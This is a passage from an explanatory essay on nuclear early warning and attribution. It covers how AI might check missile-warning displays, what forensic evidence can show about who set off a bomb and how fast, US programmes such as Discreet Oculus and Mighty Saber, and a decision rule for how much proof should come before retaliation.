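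Engineers can fill the gap with simulations, but a program trained on simulated attacks learns to recognize the simulations. It might well have rated the display of 9 November 1979 as a textbook attack, because the exercise behind it was designed to look like one. It would probably have flagged the random twos of June 1980 as anomalous. Its performance on one kind of false alarm would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

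### Where AI could help, and where it could weaken the check

The case for using AI to improve assessment is strong for incidents like those of June 1980. A program could have compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the satellite and radar data in a fraction of a second and warned SAC of any mismatch before any crew reached its aircraft. If AI also confirmed real threats faster, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect, a president would have more time to decide.

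A government could also use the saved minutes to launch sooner, or to give officers less time to check. As software takes over more of the comparison, officers will get less practice at it. If the software is nearly always right, an officer who overrules it will usually be wrong, so after a few years overruling it may look like poor judgement. It is reasonable to worry that human confirmation will become a formality, because this could happen without anybody changing the rules.

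AI would be safest as an extra check on the existing displays, with no power to hide a sensor report or raise the alert by itself. It could flag a mismatch, such as NORAD's screens showing 2,000 missiles while the satellites showed none, and officers could confirm it from the direct feeds. A program that replaced those feeds with a single estimate of the chance of attack would be more convenient, but it would remove the evidence that officers relied on in 1979 and 1980.

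## Does a confirmed detonation show who attacked?

Satellites can show that a nuclear weapon has exploded, but not who set it off or why. A president with perfect evidence of an explosion could therefore still retaliate against the wrong country. *Nuclear Forensics* (Chichester, 2024), a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory, lists the questions a president would ask after a nuclear attack, including who did it, whether there are more weapons, where this one came from and "Was it ours?"

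### Explosions with more than one possible author

A country's own weapon might explode by accident, as could have happened at Thule in 1968. The United States could rule this out by checking its own weapons, but governments on bad terms with a nuclear-armed neighbour might not take the time to check. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* describes a hypothetical accidental explosion in India or Pakistan, after which that country's leaders assume the other has attacked and order retaliation.

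A terrorist group might steal a nuclear weapon, build a crude one, or get one from a government. A government might also have its own agents stage the explosion to look like terrorism. A terrorist group might hope that two nuclear powers would blame each other. As early as 1947, an FBI memo concluded that someone could smuggle a complete atomic bomb into the United States as freight and set it off by remote control.

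The launch point of a submarine's missile does not make clear which country fired it. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India all operate submarines armed with ballistic missiles, and North Korea has tested missiles from under water. The location, the way the engines burned and intelligence about which submarines were at sea might narrow the list to two or three countries, which would help an investigator but is a poor basis for choosing a target.

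Finally, a government might use one nuclear weapon in a regional war and deny it. When the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, North Korea denied responsibility although no other culprit was plausible. An article in *The National Interest* describes a scenario in which Russia uses a low-yield weapon and either calls it a conventional bomb or blames the United States or Britain. Detonation sensors could quickly disprove the first story but not the second. Even a weak denial might be enough of an excuse for a NATO member that wanted to stay out of a collective response.

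### What a missile track adds

A track connects the explosion to a launch point. If missile-warning sensors follow a missile from a Russian silo field, and a weapon explodes at the predicted place and time, a smuggled bomb or a storage accident becomes very hard to believe. Suppose that unrelated nuclear explosions happened once a year, which is far too often. The chance of one in the same two minutes would be:

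2 / 525,600 = 0.000004

That is about 1 in 260,000, before counting the further coincidence of its happening in the right place.

The track does not show whether the Russian government ordered the launch or, if it did, whether it was responding to a false alarm of its own. A president could ask, but the Russian government might say the launch was an accident whether or not that was true, so the number of missiles would be better evidence than its answer.

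Without a track, investigators have no launch point, no direction and no count of weapons still on the way. But the lack of a track does not rule out an attack by a foreign state. Harvey's low-flying cruise missile might leave none, and a satellite or radar might have been out of service. The detonation sensors would have recorded the explosion equally well whether the bomb came by missile, aircraft or lorry.

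### How long attribution takes

Attribution combines intelligence, police work and nuclear forensics, the scientific study of a weapon's signals and debris. The American Physical Society and AAAS published a timetable for the forensic part in *Nuclear Forensics* (2008). The table adds the missile track and the sensor data to that timetable.

| Evidence | When it is available | What it can reveal |
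|---|---|---|
| Missile track | Before the explosion | Launch area, and perhaps the type of missile |
| Satellite and ground sensors | Seconds to hours | That the explosion was nuclear, its place and its yield |
| First tests of debris | Hours to days | Whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium, and whether the design was simple |
| Detailed laboratory analysis | Several days after samples arrive, or longer | The fuel's composition, and whether it resembles debris from known tests |
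| Reconstruction of the weapon | Weeks to months | The most likely design, and whether it matches a known one |

A few hundred nanograms of debris, about a billionth of the fission products, is enough for laboratory analysis. Getting a representative sample is harder because some elements condense sooner than others as the fireball cools, so debris from the ground and debris from the cloud have different compositions. Collectors need several samples from both, but the crater is too radioactive to enter at first.

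Analysts then compare the results with records and stored samples of known materials. This is less precise than matching a fingerprint and usually only rules broad groups of sources in or out. In 2008, more than 40 countries had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb.

In an international exercise that Chichester describes, laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organisation examined two batches of uranium pellets made from the same source materials. The laboratories could not tell the batches apart by their isotopes, the different forms of uranium in the pellets, and had to use physical structure and impurities instead. An explosion vaporises the material and destroys its physical structure, so investigators working from fallout would have lost one of those two clues.

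Even a perfect match between the debris and a known source shows where the material came from, not who used it. If debris pointed to a Pakistani reactor, for example, the government might have ordered the attack, an officer might have sold the plutonium, or thieves might have taken it. Only intelligence or police work could show which of these happened.

### Discreet Oculus and Mighty Saber

Sensors near the explosion can shorten this process. Weapon designers told the National Academies' *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics*, published in 2021, that one of the most useful measurements is the reaction-time history, a record of how the nuclear reaction developed, which helps analysts work out the design without waiting for debris. The Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the detonation sensors on GPS satellites cannot measure it. HigherGov's *National Technical Nuclear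 Forensics* describes Air Force software meant to extract it from the data of SABRS sensors in higher orbits. These findings may be consistent, because SABRS mainly detects high-altitude explosions, which have less air between them and the sensors.

The Pentagon developed a ground network called Discreet Oculus for cities. Papers that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2022) released list up to nine types of sensor, including ones that record light, gamma rays, radio waves, ground shock, sound and air pressure. The rooftop pressure sensor measures blast waves of up to one pound per square inch, roughly enough to break windows, so the most useful pressure sensors would be some distance from the bomb. All the stations send their readings to a data centre at Patrick Air Force Base in Florida.

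By August 2015 the Boston stations were sending data, and engineers were installing others in Washington, New York and Newark. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Prompt Diagnostic System* (2017), a draft contract notice, described plans for 80 sensor locations, which the Air Force would take over gradually. The Air Force now runs the programme, but the number of those locations now working does not appear to be public. If an explosion happened abroad or in a city without stations, investigators would have to rely on satellites, distant seismic stations and debris.

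Mighty Saber, a demonstration of the whole forensic process, ran from 27 July to 21 August 2015, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *MIGHTY SABER Technology Demonstration* (2015). Sixteen organisations, including the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security, practised combining signals from the ground network with the slower analysis of debris. The agency reported that the demonstration met every objective and gave the government its first baseline for how well the process works.

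That was the developer's assessment of its own system, and the explosion was simulated. The agency's modellers had divided part of New York into blocks two metres wide and one metre high to calculate how buildings would scatter and block the signals. But the agency acknowledged in its slides that "almost no experimental data exists" to check such calculations for gamma rays, light and the electromagnetic pulse. The first test of all the light-speed sensors against one real source, a radiation machine in New Mexico, came two months after Mighty Saber. The demonstration is therefore decent evidence that the agencies could work together, but much weaker evidence that they would have correctly identified a real bomb.

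### North Korea, October 2006

North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, shows how long one of these steps can take. Seismic stations recorded the explosion within minutes, but the US government took about a week to confirm that it was nuclear.

The Federation of American Scientists' *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear* explains the delay. Analysts can use seismic waves to distinguish an explosion from a small earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a conventional one. The yield was less than a kiloton, probably about half a kiloton. The United States was then planning a conventional test with 700 tons of explosive, equivalent to almost 600 tons of TNT. North Korea could have brought that much to the site in about 28 lorries carrying 25 tons each, so it could have faked a nuclear test with conventional explosives.

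Radioactive debris from an underground test can show what the bomb was made of, depending on what escapes. Gas that seeps slowly through rock may contain little except xenon, which can also come from a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. A faster leak also releases particles, which reveal more about the bomb. Anonymous officials said North Korea's 2006 bomb used plutonium, which suggests that American aircraft had collected a good sample.

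Detecting xenon within a week was fairly lucky. A monitoring station in Japan did not detect xenon from North Korea's test of 12 February 2013 until 8 April, 55 days later.

An explosion in the open air would be much easier to recognise. Satellites would detect the flash at once, half a kiloton of conventional explosive could not imitate it, and debris would rise into the wind instead of having to escape through granite. Nobody had to ask whose bomb exploded in 2006, because it was under North Korean soil and the government had announced the test in advance. If an unclaimed bomb exploded in a city, investigators would know within minutes that it was nuclear, but they might spend weeks working out whose it was.

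Responsibility can also stay in dispute when the physical evidence is good. In September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe and Asia detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The weather immediately pointed to Russia as the source, yet European scientists were still publishing what they called "irrefutable proof" of the source in June 2020.

### The American programme since 2021

The National Academies found that US forensic capabilities had improved since 2010 and that budgets had risen until 2016, but that most areas still lacked resources. No single body set priorities across the agencies, and the committee met only a few people who could explain what a working system should look like. Several officials told the committee that "the walls would come down" between classified databases after an attack. The committee thought this was a mistake and recommended that agencies practise sharing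 the data beforehand. It also wanted unannounced exercises with real decision-makers. Organisers had reduced the scope of the main exercise so far, Pathfinder in 2019.

In January 2021 a presidential memorandum began moving the lead on nuclear forensics from Homeland Security to the National Nuclear Security Administration. In its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* budget for the 2027 fiscal year, the Department of Energy asks Congress for $83.3 million for operational forensics, a rise of 32 per cent, and $30.0 million for forensic research, a cut of 21 per cent. The combined request is about an eighth more than in 2026. The department wants to turn laboratory tests into portable tools, train more responders and expand its archive of nuclear materials.

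Portable tools could save days, so the shift makes sense in the short term. The cut to research is harder to defend, because forensic scientists almost never have a real explosion to analyse, and the Academies regard research as what keeps them skilled and available.

### How much proof before retaliating

Some planners think a large attack reveals who launched it. A slide in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's papers describes the Cold War adversary as known and says that "uncertainties were overcome with yield and quantity". This seems right about the attacker's identity. Very few governments could send hundreds of missiles at the United States, and each missile would leave a track, so laboratory analysis of the debris would add nothing a president needed to know.

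The same slide contrasts this with a newer threat, a limited attack by an unknown adversary. Blair and colleagues oppose prompt retaliation even after a large attack. Their case against it is stronger after a single bomb, which would leave almost all US forces intact.

The National Interest objects that leaders would want, and the public would expect, a response long before a laboratory could deliver confident results. That is realistic, but the American Physical Society and AAAS warn that such pressure could lead to "mistaken or opportunistic identification" of the source. The most urgent task would be to stop a second bomb. The government whose material went into the first might be the only one that knew how much more was missing, and attacking it would destroy the best source of that information.

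A simple rule shows why the standard of proof should vary. Let p be the probability that a particular state is responsible. Let W be the harm done by striking it if it is innocent, and L the loss from waiting if it is guilty. If retaliation is justified at all, striking at once makes sense only when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected harm from a mistake:

p × L > (1 − p) × W

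So p must be greater than W / (W + L). If a wrong strike would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the president needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. If it would be only ten times as bad, 91 per cent is enough. Nobody can measure W or L, but the less a president would lose by waiting, the more proof the president should require.

| What the sensors show | Who could be responsible | A reasonable standard |
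|---|---|---|
| One explosion, no track | Any state, a non-state group, or nobody on purpose | Wait for forensic and intelligence results, even if they take weeks |
| One explosion, with a track from the open sea | A few navies | Wait until intelligence identifies the submarine |
| One explosion, with a track from a known missile field | That state, perhaps by accident or without authority | Contact its government and watch for more launches |
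| Hundreds of tracks and many matching explosions | The state that owns the missile fields | Identity needs no further proof |

The size of an attack is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is to wait. A single cruise missile that destroyed Washington would be a very small attack, perhaps with no track, but it could kill the president and most of the successors. The military would have the least evidence of who launched it just when it feared that more missiles were coming and that nobody would be left to give an order. A successor who could survive such an attack, which Pentagon analysts called for in 1978, could give investigators the weeks they need. That would be better than lowering the standard of proof, because the survivors might then attack a country that had done nothing.
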